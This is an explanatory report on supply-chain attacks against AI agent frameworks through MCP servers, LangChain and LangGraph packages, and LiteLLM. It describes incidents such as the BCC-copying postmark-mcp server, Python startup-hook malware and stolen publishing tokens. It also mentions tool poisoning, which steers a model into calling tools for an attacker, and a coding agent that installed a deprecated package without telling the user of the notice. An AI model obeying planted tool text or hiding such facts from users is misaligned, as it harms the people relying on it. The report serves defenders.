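# Supply-chain compromise of AI agent frameworks through MCP servers and LangChain and LangGraph components

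## How an agent framework comes to run other people's code

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on software through something its makers took from outside, such as a library, plug-in, build tool or online service. The victim installs the component or connects to it on purpose, so the attacker does not have to break into the victim's system. The attacker usually gains *initial access*, a first foothold in a system, and can then, for example, steal passwords or move on to other machines. The foothold can be on a developer's laptop, a build system (a server that assembles and tests software automatically) or the servers that run a company's products.

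AI agents depend on outside components for nearly everything they do. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email or open a file by itself. An *agent* is a program that runs a model in a loop and acts on its output. The program gives the model a task and a list of *tools*, which are functions that the model can call through the program. Each tool is listed with a name, a text description and its inputs. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats this until a reply contains no tool calls. An *agent framework*, such as LangChain, LangGraph or Microsoft Agent Framework, supplies this loop and connections to model providers, databases and other services. Ordinary software, rather than the model, executes every action, and a developer who builds on a framework has usually written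 very little of that software.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An email company, for example, can publish one program with email tools, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. As of July 2026, the main official development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller, but use is clearly rising. Runkle (2026), in *MCP in LangChain*, reported that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had grown 98-fold during the year.

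The protocol's maintainers name each version of the specification by its date. The current version is 2026-07-28, and the November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) sets a target date of March 30, 2027 for the next one.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The *host* is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or an agent a company has built with LangChain. It communicates with the model, keeps the conversation and controls which connections are allowed. For each server in use, the host creates a separate *MCP client*, the code that connects to that server. The *MCP server* is the program that offers tools and data, and it is the part that outsiders write. The protocol's maintainers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build". A sample server in LangChain's documentation, which adds and multiplies numbers,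 takes only about a dozen lines of Python.

The client and server exchange messages over a *transport*, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ones. With the *stdio transport*, the client starts the server as a local process and exchanges lines of text with it through standard input and output, the channels that command-line programs ordinarily use to read and print. With *Streamable HTTP*, the server is already running, usually on its operator's machines, and the client sends it web requests. The messages have the same meaning either way, but the security difference is large because stdio runs the server author's code on the user's machine, whereas HTTP sends the user's data to code on someone else's machine.

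Until this year, client and server opened each connection with a handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), version 2026-07-28 removed it, and every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client may ask what the server supports before it requests the list of tools with a `tools/list` message. The host passes the tools' names, descriptions and inputs to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the function and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's input. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may change its list over time, and a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. "Should" marks a recommendation in a specification, so a client that runs every call without asking can still conform.

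With stdio, the client must start the server program before it can request the list of tools, so the server's code has already run on the user's machine by the time the list arrives.

### LangChain and LangGraph in separate packages

LangChain, a framework maintained by a company of the same name, and its sister framework LangGraph are each split into several packages. The package `langchain-core` contains the shared definitions of models, tools and similar components, and `langchain` builds agents on top of them. Integration packages such as `langchain-openai` connect to one provider each, and LangChain keeps them separate so that each can have its own versions and stay lightweight. Older functions are in `langchain-classic`. Developers use LangGraph for agents with many steps and persistent state. The *langchain-ai/langgraph* page on the package index deps.dev lists eight packages from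 its repository on PyPI, the public registry for Python. They include libraries that save an agent's state in a SQLite or Postgres database, which developers must install separately, according to LangChain's *LangGraph v0.2*.

LangChain numbers its packages independently. One recent release of LangGraph's base library for saved state is *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2*, while a release of `langchain-classic` is numbered 1.0.7. A team that knows only that it is "on the latest LangChain" therefore can't tell whether a particular flaw affects it. It has to check the exact packages and versions it has installed, including packages that were installed only as dependencies of others.

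For most of MCP's history, an additional package, `langchain-mcp-adapters`, connected the protocol to these frameworks. A developer gives it a list of servers, each with either a launch command or a web address. The adapter connects to every server, fetches its tool list and wraps each entry as a LangChain tool. The server supplies the tool's name, description and inputs, and the tool's function sends a `tools/call` message to the server and returns the result. The earlier edition of LangChain's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* states that each call opens a new session with the server by default. The agent can use the wrapped tool exactly like one the developer wrote, and the agent loop applies no extra checks to it.

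The adapter brings in outside code before it connects to any server. *langchain-mcp-adapters 0.3.1* (Barda, 2026) lists three direct dependencies, including the official Python kit for MCP, version 1.24.0 or later. Unless the project has a lock file, which records the exact versions to use, a new installation normally takes the newest compatible release, so the agent can end up including a release that somebody else published an hour ago.

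In September 2026 LangChain moved the bridge into its main Python package as `langchain.mcp`. It is still in beta and is built on FastMCP, a separate open-source library for MCP clients and servers. LangChain now tells Python users to uninstall the old adapter. In JavaScript the adapter remains a separate package, `@langchain/mcp-adapters`, now at version 2.0.

### An email server, from configuration line to first call

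Suppose a developer wants an agent that can send mail and finds a suitable server on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. The package in this example is honest and its name is invented. The developer adds an entry to the host application's configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/mail-server"],
      "env": { "MAIL_API_KEY": "..." }
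    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Connect local servers* explains a very similar entry part by part. `mail` is a label for people, `npx` is the program to start, and `-y` confirms the installation in advance. The package name comes next. The `env` line gives the server a key to the developer's account with a mail provider. So far only the host's own code has run. The entry is plain text, and the developer may well have copied it from the package's web page.

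When the host starts up, its client runs the command. `npx` is a *package runner*, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step; the Python counterpart is `uvx`. The runner comes from the makers of the packaging tools and runs under the developer's own user account. Unless a usable copy of the mail server is already on the machine, `npx` fetches it from npm, along with every package it depends on. There can be dozens of these, written by people the developer has never heard of. `npx` normally prompts before installing a new package, but the `-y` flag skips the prompt, as Anthropic's *MCP quickstart* explains. A background launch can hardly do without the flag, because there is no terminal window where anyone could answer.

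How the developer writes the line determines which release is downloaded. Anthropic's example ends in `@latest`, and so does a `uvx` example in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tools*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, another agent framework. Each time such a server starts, it can run whatever the publisher released most recently. An exact version number would pin the server, but not necessarily the packages it depends on.

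The runner then starts the server, which runs the mail package author's code on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers warn that such a server can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The mail server needs only one key and a network connection, but it could also read source code, saved cloud passwords or the keys the developer uses to log in to other machines. MCP itself does not confine the server, so preventing this access requires a sandbox or a restriction in the operating system.

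Some frameworks limit what the new process inherits. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, named values that a program can pass on to the programs it starts. Pydantic's Python framework, which also launches stdio servers, does not pass these variables on by default. This helps protect keys the server doesn't need, but the server can still reach files and the key it needs for its work. OpenAI tells users of its Agents API that code running in the environment can read a stdio server's credentials, and that code includes every dependency.

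MCP also limits what a server receives through messages. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server should not be able to see into another. This limit is useful against a remote server, which receives nothing but messages. It is weaker against a local server because, if the host stores conversations on disk, a process running under the same user account may be able to open the files.

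Next the client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns a tool called, say, `send_email`, with a one-sentence description and three inputs for address, subject and text. The user asks the agent to write to a colleague. The model outputs a call to `send_email` with the inputs filled in, and a careful host shows this to the user and waits for approval. The client forwards the call to the server, which runs its function and contacts the mail provider with the key from the configuration file. That function is the package author's code, running with the developer's local permissions. The server can do whatever the key allows at the mail provider, which may be much more than sending one message, and it handles the full text of every email it sends.

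If the entry held a web address instead of a command, there would be no runner, download or local process. The server's operator would run the code on other machines and would receive the access token and each call's inputs, but could not view the developer's files directly. If a company puts the stdio version behind a public website, the process starts on the company's server with the web service's permissions. Barda cautions developers about this in a comment in the adapter's sample code, which says that stdio was meant primarily for applications on a user's own machine and that a web service may not need MCP at all.

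### Five moments at which package code can run

The mail server's own code ran when the client launched the server and again when the model called its tool. Package code can also run at other points, some of them earlier, and the table includes those in a Python agent built with LangChain.

| Moment | What sets it off | What the code can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installation script | An installer or package runner sets up the package or one of its dependencies | Everything open to the installing account, which on a build system may include keys for publishing software |
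| Interpreter startup hook | Any Python program starts in the environment that holds the package | Whatever that program can reach, whether or not it uses the package |
| Import | A program loads the package | The program's own memory, including the agent's model keys and conversations |
| Server launch | An MCP client starts a stdio server | The user's files, plus the credentials in the configuration entry |
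| Tool call | The model requests the tool and the host lets the call through | The same as at launch, plus the inputs that the model wrote |

An installation script is a command that a package's author has the installer run during setup, for example to compile a component. Any npm package in the dependency tree can declare one, and npm runs it unless its settings forbid it. In Python, ready-built packages, called wheels, install by copying files, but a package that arrives as source code can run its own build code during installation.

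The startup hook is the least familiar of the five. Each time Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files are meant to add folders to the search path, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. A package that installs a `.pth` file can therefore run code the next time Python starts, even if no program imports the package. Running the project's tests or an unrelated script in the same environment is enough to trigger it. A wheel can include a `.pth` file, so disabling installation scripts does not help. The hook's reach depends on the environment. `uvx` gives each tool an isolated environment, so a hook in a mail server does not affect the developer's other Python programs, but a hook in a LangChain integration package is installed in the agent's own environment and runs whenever the agent starts.

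Framework components and MCP servers differ most in how they are loaded. An MCP server over stdio runs as a separate process, which the host can sandbox. An integration package or checkpoint library is imported into the agent's own process, so it shares memory with the code that holds the model provider's key and the user's conversation. There is no protocol between them through which anyone could inspect or refuse a request.

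Of the five moments, only the tool call depends on the model, and it is the only one covered by the human approval that the MCP specification recommends for tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also requires a check at server launch for clients that offer one-click setup of local servers. The client must show the exact command in full and get the user's approval before running it. For the mail server, the user would see `npx -y @example/mail-server`, which is accurate but doesn't show what the package contains.

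### Code, configuration and text

An attacker can try to control a component's code, the configuration that starts it, or the text and data that pass through it. Controlling the code is the most direct method. The attacker must get a package onto the victim's machine, either under a misleading name or as a new release of a package the victim already trusts. The malicious code can then run at any of the five moments. The model's quality doesn't matter here, because installation, startup, import and launch all happen without the model.

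An attacker who controls the configuration has similar power without needing a malicious package. The `command` field can name any program on the machine, and the client will start it with the user's permissions before it has any evidence that the program is an MCP server. Security researchers and MCP's maintainers disagree over whether this is a vulnerability or the intended function of a launch command. In practice, the risk depends largely on whether the file's contents come from the developer, a project the developer downloaded, or a web form that accepts server settings from strangers.

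Text and data can also be dangerous. The model reads tool descriptions and emails, and an attacker who writes instructions into a tool description (tool poisoning) may get the model to call other, genuine tools on the attacker's behalf. The effect depends on how the model responds and which tools it has. Saved data carries a different risk, which does not involve the model. A framework may run code when it rebuilds program objects from a file or from a LangGraph checkpoint (the saved state of an agent).

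These categories overlap when a program treats text as an instruction to run code. LangChain's new adapter is built on FastMCP, which accepts a plain string as a server address and checks whether it is a file path before checking whether it is a web address. If the string names an existing Python or JavaScript file, FastMCP launches that file as a process. LangChain's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that such strings often come from configuration or a model's output, so the adapter rejects any string that does not have the form of a web address.

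## Packages that imitate MCP and LangChain components

The easiest way for an attacker to get code onto a developer's machine is to publish a package under a name that the developer mistakes for another. The attacker needs a free npm or PyPI account but doesn't have to break into anything. Both registries give an unused name to the first publisher to use it, without requiring proof of a connection to the product in the name.

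npm has a partial remedy, the *scope*, which is the part of a package name that starts with `@`. Only LangChain can publish inside `@langchain`, so `@langchain/langgraph` comes from LangChain's own account. But scopes also go to the first comer, and the developer has to know that LangChain's is `@langchain` and not `@langgraphjs`. Names on PyPI have no such prefix. `langchain-core` is LangChain's, but anyone could have registered `langchain-core-mcp`, and in 2026 someone did.

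The package's web page is little help in spotting an imitation, because the publisher writes the description and supplies the link to the source code. In *npx Confusion*, an account of research at the security company Aikido, Eriksen points out that when `npx` asks for confirmation before installing a package, it shows only the name and version number, not who published the package or when. An MCP configuration entry with the `-y` flag skips this prompt.

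### The copied email server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. A Postmark employee wrote an MCP server for the service, and the code was public on GitHub. Postmark had not published the server on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was available there. A publisher with the handle phanpak took the name and uploaded a copy of Postmark's code, which at first worked like the original.

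The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added one line of code, which put an outside address in the BCC field of every email the server sent. The address was at a domain that Koi linked to the publisher, and the ordinary recipients saw nothing unusual. Koi called this the first malicious MCP server discovered in real use.

One line of code was enough because the server added the extra recipient after any approval that the host had asked the user for, and the model received the usual report of success. The package didn't need an installation script, a startup hook or the user's files. Even a sandbox that allowed it only its key and its connection to Postmark would not have stopped it, because the copies went out through Postmark like all the other mail.

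Koi's scanner flagged the new version, and the company published its report on 25 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The publisher did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm, which prevented new installations but left installed copies running. Snyk's advisory *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), issued a day after Koi's report, recommends that anyone who had used the package since mid-September assume exposure, uninstall the package, replace any credentials sent through it and search their mail logs for the copied emails. A password reset or access key in a copied email could have given the publisher initial access to other systems. None of these accounts reports such a break-in or names a victim.

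Sources disagree about the package's history before version 1.0.16. Koi described 15 clean versions, 1,500 downloads every week and a tool that teams had trusted for months. The Hacker News reported that the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later, and that the package reached 1,643 downloads in all. The version and download counts are compatible, because a publisher can release 15 versions in two days and a package that existed for about ten days could have had 1,500 of its downloads in one week. But teams could not have trusted the package for months if it was first uploaded in mid-September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a page in that company's catalogue of scanned packages, lists a later version, 1.0.18, released nine days before the company's malware report. If that report came at about the same time as Koi's, version 1.0.18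 also dates from mid-September, so the shorter history is better supported.

The download count is also a less reliable measure of users than it seems. Eriksen, who has published many empty placeholder packages on npm, estimates that security scanners and mirror sites automatically download each new version 60 to 100 times. At that rate, the 18 or so versions of `postmark-mcp` would have drawn about 1,100 to 1,800 automatic downloads, which could account for most or all of the 1,643.

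Koi based its damage estimates on the figure of 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use and counted each as one organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi openly presented the calculation as a guess, and no step in it rests on a measurement. Others then repeated the numbers without the assumptions. Infosecurity Magazine described the 300 organisations as about 20% of 15,000 users, but 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

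### Misspellings and plausible additions

`postmark-mcp` had the exact name of the genuine project. Most imitators use a similar name because the real one is usually taken. The oldest method is *typosquatting*, which means registering a likely misspelling. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives the example `mcp-server-filesytem`, which is missing the second "s" in "filesystem". Registries can catch some of these names automatically. For example, npm rejected certain names Eriksen tried to register because they were too similar to existing packages.

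A fake package is harder to catch when its name adds a plausible word to a real project's name than when it misspells that name. Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* examined 4,309 malicious packages that imitated real ones and classed only 9% as misspellings. The other 91% had names that looked like a plug-in, a configuration package or some other helper for a well-known project. Adding a word at the end was the most common tactic, at 43.6% of those observed. These are shares of the malicious packages that Sonatype confirmed, so they do not show which kind of name fools more people, and the registries' own filters presumably reduce the share of misspellings. Sonatype found the imitations concentrated around projects such as the web framework React, where developers expect many small add-on packages from different publishers. LangChain is a similar project because it has separate integration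 packages.

MCP servers are even more prone to imitation by name, because a legitimate server's name is usually a product name plus "mcp". In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 listings of MCP servers in June and July 2025 from six sources: npm, the MCP registry Smithery, and four directories that mostly link to code hosted elsewhere. Some listings led to the same code, so the number of distinct servers is lower. They grouped the npm packages whose names differed only in the part added to the base name, as `example-mcp` and `example-mcp-server` would. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers.

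Li and Gao call the corresponding attack *affix-squatting*. Their figure measures the opportunity for it, and they did not report that the packages in these groups were malicious. Unrelated publishers can each write a legitimate server for the same database, but a developer who wants the database company's own server may find several candidates and be unable to tell from the names alone which, if any, is official.

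### Two imitations of LangChain and LangGraph

In the spring of 2026, attackers twice targeted this framework family with packages that looked like plausible additions to it. OSV's *MAL-2026-2509* (2026), an entry of 7 April in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, concerns `@langgraphjs/toolkit` on npm. The package posed as a utility for the JavaScript edition of LangGraph and listed the genuine `@langchain/langgraph` and `@langchain/core` as dependencies, so anyone who checked what it installed would have seen real LangChain software. The download lacked the file that a program would load to use the toolkit. In practice, the package consisted of an installation script that ran as soon as npm installed it.

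The script sent information about the developer to a server on Google Cloud. This included email addresses from Git settings and recent Git history, the developer's GitHub login, the labels on public SSH keys, and the names of Google Cloud projects and AWS profiles. It also sent the machine name, the username, the network domain and details of the project that had requested the package. The code described this data as anonymous diagnostics.

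The publisher could use the items on that list for reconnaissance, to learn who the developer is, which employer's network the machine is on and which cloud accounts might be worth a targeted attack. The list includes no passwords or private keys. The entry nevertheless includes GitHub's warning to treat any affected machine as fully compromised. The described behaviour alone doesn't justify that warning, but it is a sensible precaution because the publisher could change the script with each version. OSV lists four versions, 1.2.10 to 1.2.13. The analyses of the last three date from late June and early July, which suggests that the publisher was still releasing new versions long after the first warning.

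The PyPI package `langchain-core-mcp` was much more dangerous. Its name suggests that it connects LangChain to MCP, but the package that did this had the less obvious name `langchain-mcp-adapters`. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5318* (2026), published on 6 June, `langchain-core-mcp` copied the description of `langchain-core` word for word and listed LangChain's GitHub repository as its own. A developer who followed the link to check the source would have found well-maintained, harmless code unrelated to the download.

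Versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 installed two startup hooks, so the malicious code ran every time Python started in that environment. One hook was named after `langchain-core`, and someone looking through the folder could easily have mistaken it for part of the real library. The hook downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a large, deliberately unreadable script. Security tools that inspect only Python code would not have examined that script.

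The malware searched for API keys, package registry credentials, and cryptocurrency and password-manager data, then queried online services for more secrets. It also tried to publish infected packages with the credentials it found, which connects it to the worm campaigns described in the next section. The code seems to threaten to wipe the user's data if a GitHub access token is invalid. This complicates cleanup, because the usual first step after a theft is to revoke the stolen tokens.

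OSV's entry combines two analyses that classify the package differently. Amazon's describes it as an imitation of LangChain's package, while the other labels it compromised, which normally means that attackers took over an existing package. The copied description and repository link make imitation more likely. OSV gives no download or victim counts for this package or for `@langgraphjs/toolkit`.

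Corgea (2026) lists other PyPI packages from the same campaign as `langchain-core-mcp`, including some that add `mcp` to the name of a well-known library, such as `openai-mcp` and `tiktoken-mcp`, and others that misspell a library's name, such as `rsquests` for `requests` and `rlask` for `flask`.

### Names left unclaimed

Instead of inventing a confusing name, an attacker can sometimes register a name that developers and their tools already request but nobody has registered. The package runner `npx` can produce such requests because many packages install a command whose name differs from the package's own. If the package is already installed, `npx` finds the command on the machine. Otherwise, it looks on npm for a package with the command's name and offers to install it, even if a stranger registered it.

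Eriksen searched the descriptions and scripts of all npm packages for `npx` commands that named nonexistent packages, and registered those names before an attacker could. The first 14 date from July 2025, and by January 2026 there were 128. Together they had 121,539 downloads over seven months, 79% of them from three names. The most popular, with 48,356 downloads, was `openapi-generator-cli`, a command that the package `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` provides. Scanners and mirrors can explain the small totals for other names, but they can hardly explain that many downloads of a single placeholder. npm's similarity check offers little protection because it looks for near copies of existing packages. When another researcher reported the underlying behaviour in 2024, npm called it "consistent with documented expectations", according to SafeDep.

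The three most popular names had nothing to do with MCP, but `npx` is also the usual way to start an MCP server written in JavaScript. In June 2026 someone registered `mcp-server-postgres` and `mcp-server-supabase` on npm. The official servers for these two database products have scoped names, and the new packages used unscoped versions that a developer might type from memory. On installation, each package sent its author the machine's name, the working directory and a few technical details. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) notes that the author described the Postgres package as a "canary" for research into this kind of name confusion. OSV still lists it as malicious because it sent the data without consent. Anyone could have registered these obvious names for more than a year and a half after MCP appeared.

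Code editors have had the same problem with extensions. The AI editors Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are built on Microsoft's VS Code and inherited its list of recommended extensions. They download extensions from a different store, Open VSX, where some of the recommended names did not exist. A developer with the PostgreSQL database installed would see a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension whose name anyone could register. Koi registered several of these names as a precaution. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports over 500 installations of its PostgreSQL placeholder, which had no icon and was described as a placeholder.

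The Hacker News reported that Cursor, Windsurf and Google then fixed their editors, and that the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, tightened its rules. Pluto Security describes a campaign of 150 extensions that exploits a weakness that remained. When a user switches from VS Code to such an editor and imports their old extensions, the editor downloads them again by name from Open VSX, where strangers can still claim unused publisher names.

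A name can also become available again after years of legitimate use. More than 99% of the 52,539 servers that Li and Gao found in the four directories had their code on GitHub, which releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. The directories still listed 212 servers whose owners' accounts no longer existed, so a stranger could register the account name, recreate the server and take over the listing. Another 304 servers had owners who had changed their account names, and the old links worked only because GitHub forwarded visitors. Anyone who registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name takes over that link. GitHub responded that the old accounts did not exist, and Li and Gao inferred from this that the names were available. The two groups make up about 1% of the listings.

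Old GitHub links matter more if people run code straight from them. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and report that 73% included instructions to run `npx` directly on a GitHub address, with no check that the code was what its author had published. Such an installation bypasses npm's filters. The 73% figure is surprisingly high, given that Anthropic's and MCP's own instructions use package names, and Maloyan and Namiot do not explain alongside it how they selected the guides. They also give shares for the routes by which malicious servers reach users: typosquatting (34%), compromised dependencies (28%), misleading tutorials (23%) and poisoned extension stores (15%). It is unclear how installation guides could yield these shares, and they should not be read as shares of actual attacks.

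### When the agent picks the package

In all these cases, a person could have looked at the package name before installing it. With a coding agent, the user may ask only for "a GitHub server", and the model supplies a package name from what it learned in training. Sometimes no package with that name exists. *Slopsquatting* is the practice of registering package names that models make up.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one invented package name, `react-codeshift`, to a set of model-written instruction files for agents that someone added to a public repository in October 2025. The model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the files, and the name spread to 237 repositories. Eriksen registered it in January 2026. After automatic traffic on the first day, the package continued to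 get one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. A few of these downloads could have come from curious people, but an attacker needs only one download to get a foothold in a company.

Perhaps more often, the model chooses a package that was once the right choice. Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, studied transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing MCP servers that their makers had abandoned, a pattern it calls MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% does not measure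 how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared with several agents and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

These packages are genuine example servers from a collection that Anthropic published, and the danger is that nobody repairs them. Glow Labs found four serious flaws, the worst of them in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker who can get instructions to the model can make it start any program on the machine instead of the browser, using the permission the user gave for browsing. The maintainers declined to fix the flaw because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow Labs had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

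Since July 2025, npm has recorded over 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages in Glow Labs' count. This total includes downloads by automated builds and old configuration files, so it does not measure the agents' choices. It does show that deprecating a package hardly reduces its use. npm's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-puppeteer* (2025) has a deprecation notice, but `npx` still installs deprecated packages. In one session the agent looked up a package on npm, received the deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without mentioning the notice to the user. The owners can't simply withdraw the packages either, because npm allows that only when a package has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public package that depends on it. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in a week.

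Outsiders can't publish under the names of these old servers, because the names belong to MCP's own scope. But a model that recalls a name without checking it can omit the scope. OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026), the entry for `mcp-server-supabase`, warns that coding agents that use the unscoped name get an outsider's package instead of the official one. Models also tend to produce the same name for many users, so an attacker can ask a model for recommendations to find names worth registering.

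For people, the most useful check is to copy the package name from the vendor's own documentation. Postmark advises its customers to avoid any package that its documentation does not list, which would have ruled out `postmark-mcp`. Eriksen also recommends the `--no-install` option, which makes `npx` run only what is already on the machine. Agents need the check built into the program that runs them. Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, told Help Net Security that many coding agents already let a security tool inspect a command before it runs, and that this works without waiting for the makers of the agents, models or packages to make changes. Such a tool can reject a package that is deprecated or not on the company's approved list.

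## Genuine packages released by attackers

Checking a package's name against the vendor's documentation does not help if an attacker has put malicious code in the vendor's own package. Existing users receive the malicious version through ordinary updates, and so do people who use other software that depends on the package, even if they have never heard of it. In 2026, attackers twice released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many agent programs use to reach language models.

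### How a release reaches a registry

Most open-source maintainers keep their source code in a GitHub repository. Developers with write access propose changes, and the repository's *branch protection* rules can require a second person to approve a change before it enters the main version. A build pipeline then tests the code and packs it into the file that users install. Finally, the pipeline uploads the file to PyPI or npm, or a maintainer does it by hand. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, reach stores such as Docker Hub in much the same way.

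The package registry checks whether the uploader is allowed to publish under the package's name. It does not compare the uploaded file with the source code on GitHub, so a package can contain code that appears nowhere in its public repository.

For a long time, the usual proof of permission to publish was an API token, in effect a long password that a maintainer created once and stored in the pipeline's settings. Anyone who copies such a token can publish from any computer until somebody revokes it. *Trusted publishing* removes the need for a stored token. The maintainers register which repository and which workflow (a file that lists a pipeline's steps) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues it an *identity token*, a signed statement naming the repository and the workflow. The registry verifies the statement and returns a publishing token. On PyPI this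 token expires after 15 minutes, so an attacker can't use one found in old logs.

Trusted publishing verifies that an upload came from the registered workflow, but not who started the workflow or whether an attacker had changed it first.

Signing protects a file after it leaves the pipeline. The publisher signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since. This exposes tampering on a mirror site or in the registry, but anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. With *keyless signing*, the pipeline uses its identity token to obtain a certificate valid for only a few minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The certificate also names the workflow that signed the file.

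A *provenance attestation* is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package. It typically names the repository, the workflow and the commit (the exact version of the code). If an attacker uploads a package from a laptop with a stolen token, the attestation will be missing or will name the wrong repository, so a user who checks it can reject the package. However, an attacker who gets malicious code into the named commit or the build job can still release a malicious package with an accurate attestation, because an attestation is not a review of the code. The named repository is also only the one whose workflow ran, and that workflow can fetch the code it packages from somewhere else.

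### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs one interface to more than a hundred language models. Companies also run it as a gateway server between their applications and the model providers, where it holds keys to many providers. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported more than 95 million downloads of the package a month. Many users never chose to install it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can bring it in as a dependency, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns.

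The March attack began with Trivy, a software security scanner made by Aqua Security. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how a group known as TeamPCP took over a service account of the Trivy project on 19 March and published a malicious version, 0.69.4. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels of the ready-made Trivy step for GitHub pipelines, so pipelines that specified an older version by its label could also run the malicious code.

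LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, report that the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version. They also report that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained the permanent tokens for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read all these tokens, although a vulnerability scanner needs none of them.

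At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly, without using LiteLLM's pipeline or changing its source code on GitHub. LiteLLM at first suspected that somebody had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but later attributed the upload to the tokens stolen from the pipeline.

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server file and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup hook, so the code also ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords and credentials for the main cloud services, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. ITPro reported that the security company Endor Labs found the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes,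 a system for running containers across many servers. It could install a backdoor that regularly checked for more programs to run.

The attack was discovered because the malicious package crashed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch investigated after a crash inside the code editor Cursor and found that the two versions had no matching release on GitHub.

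Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which stops new downloads. Some reports at the time said two to three hours, and LiteLLM asks everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. That window runs to 16:00 because, according to Dholakia and Jaff, the files had been deleted by then. The wider window is also a sensible precaution, because a company's internal mirror of PyPI may have kept serving copies after the quarantine. For PyPI itself, 40 minutes is the best-supported figure, since LiteLLM worked with the registry on the removal.

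At an even rate, LiteLLM's 95 million downloads a month come to about 88,000 in those 40 minutes. That figure covers all versions, and projects pinned to an older version did not receive the malicious code. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image did not receive it either, because the company had pinned the image's dependencies.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another company, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. These figures are stronger evidence of the damage than download counts because they are based on the stolen data itself. However, they may differ from the number of companies that installed the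 package, because one victim's files can contain credentials for its customers and suppliers, or their addresses.

### From a forgotten key to a signed release

LiteLLM stopped publishing and rebuilt its pipeline. Version 1.83.0, released on 30 March, was the first from the new pipeline. The company separated security scans from publishing, began moving to trusted publishing on PyPI and signed its container images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that releases went through a private repository and that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish them.

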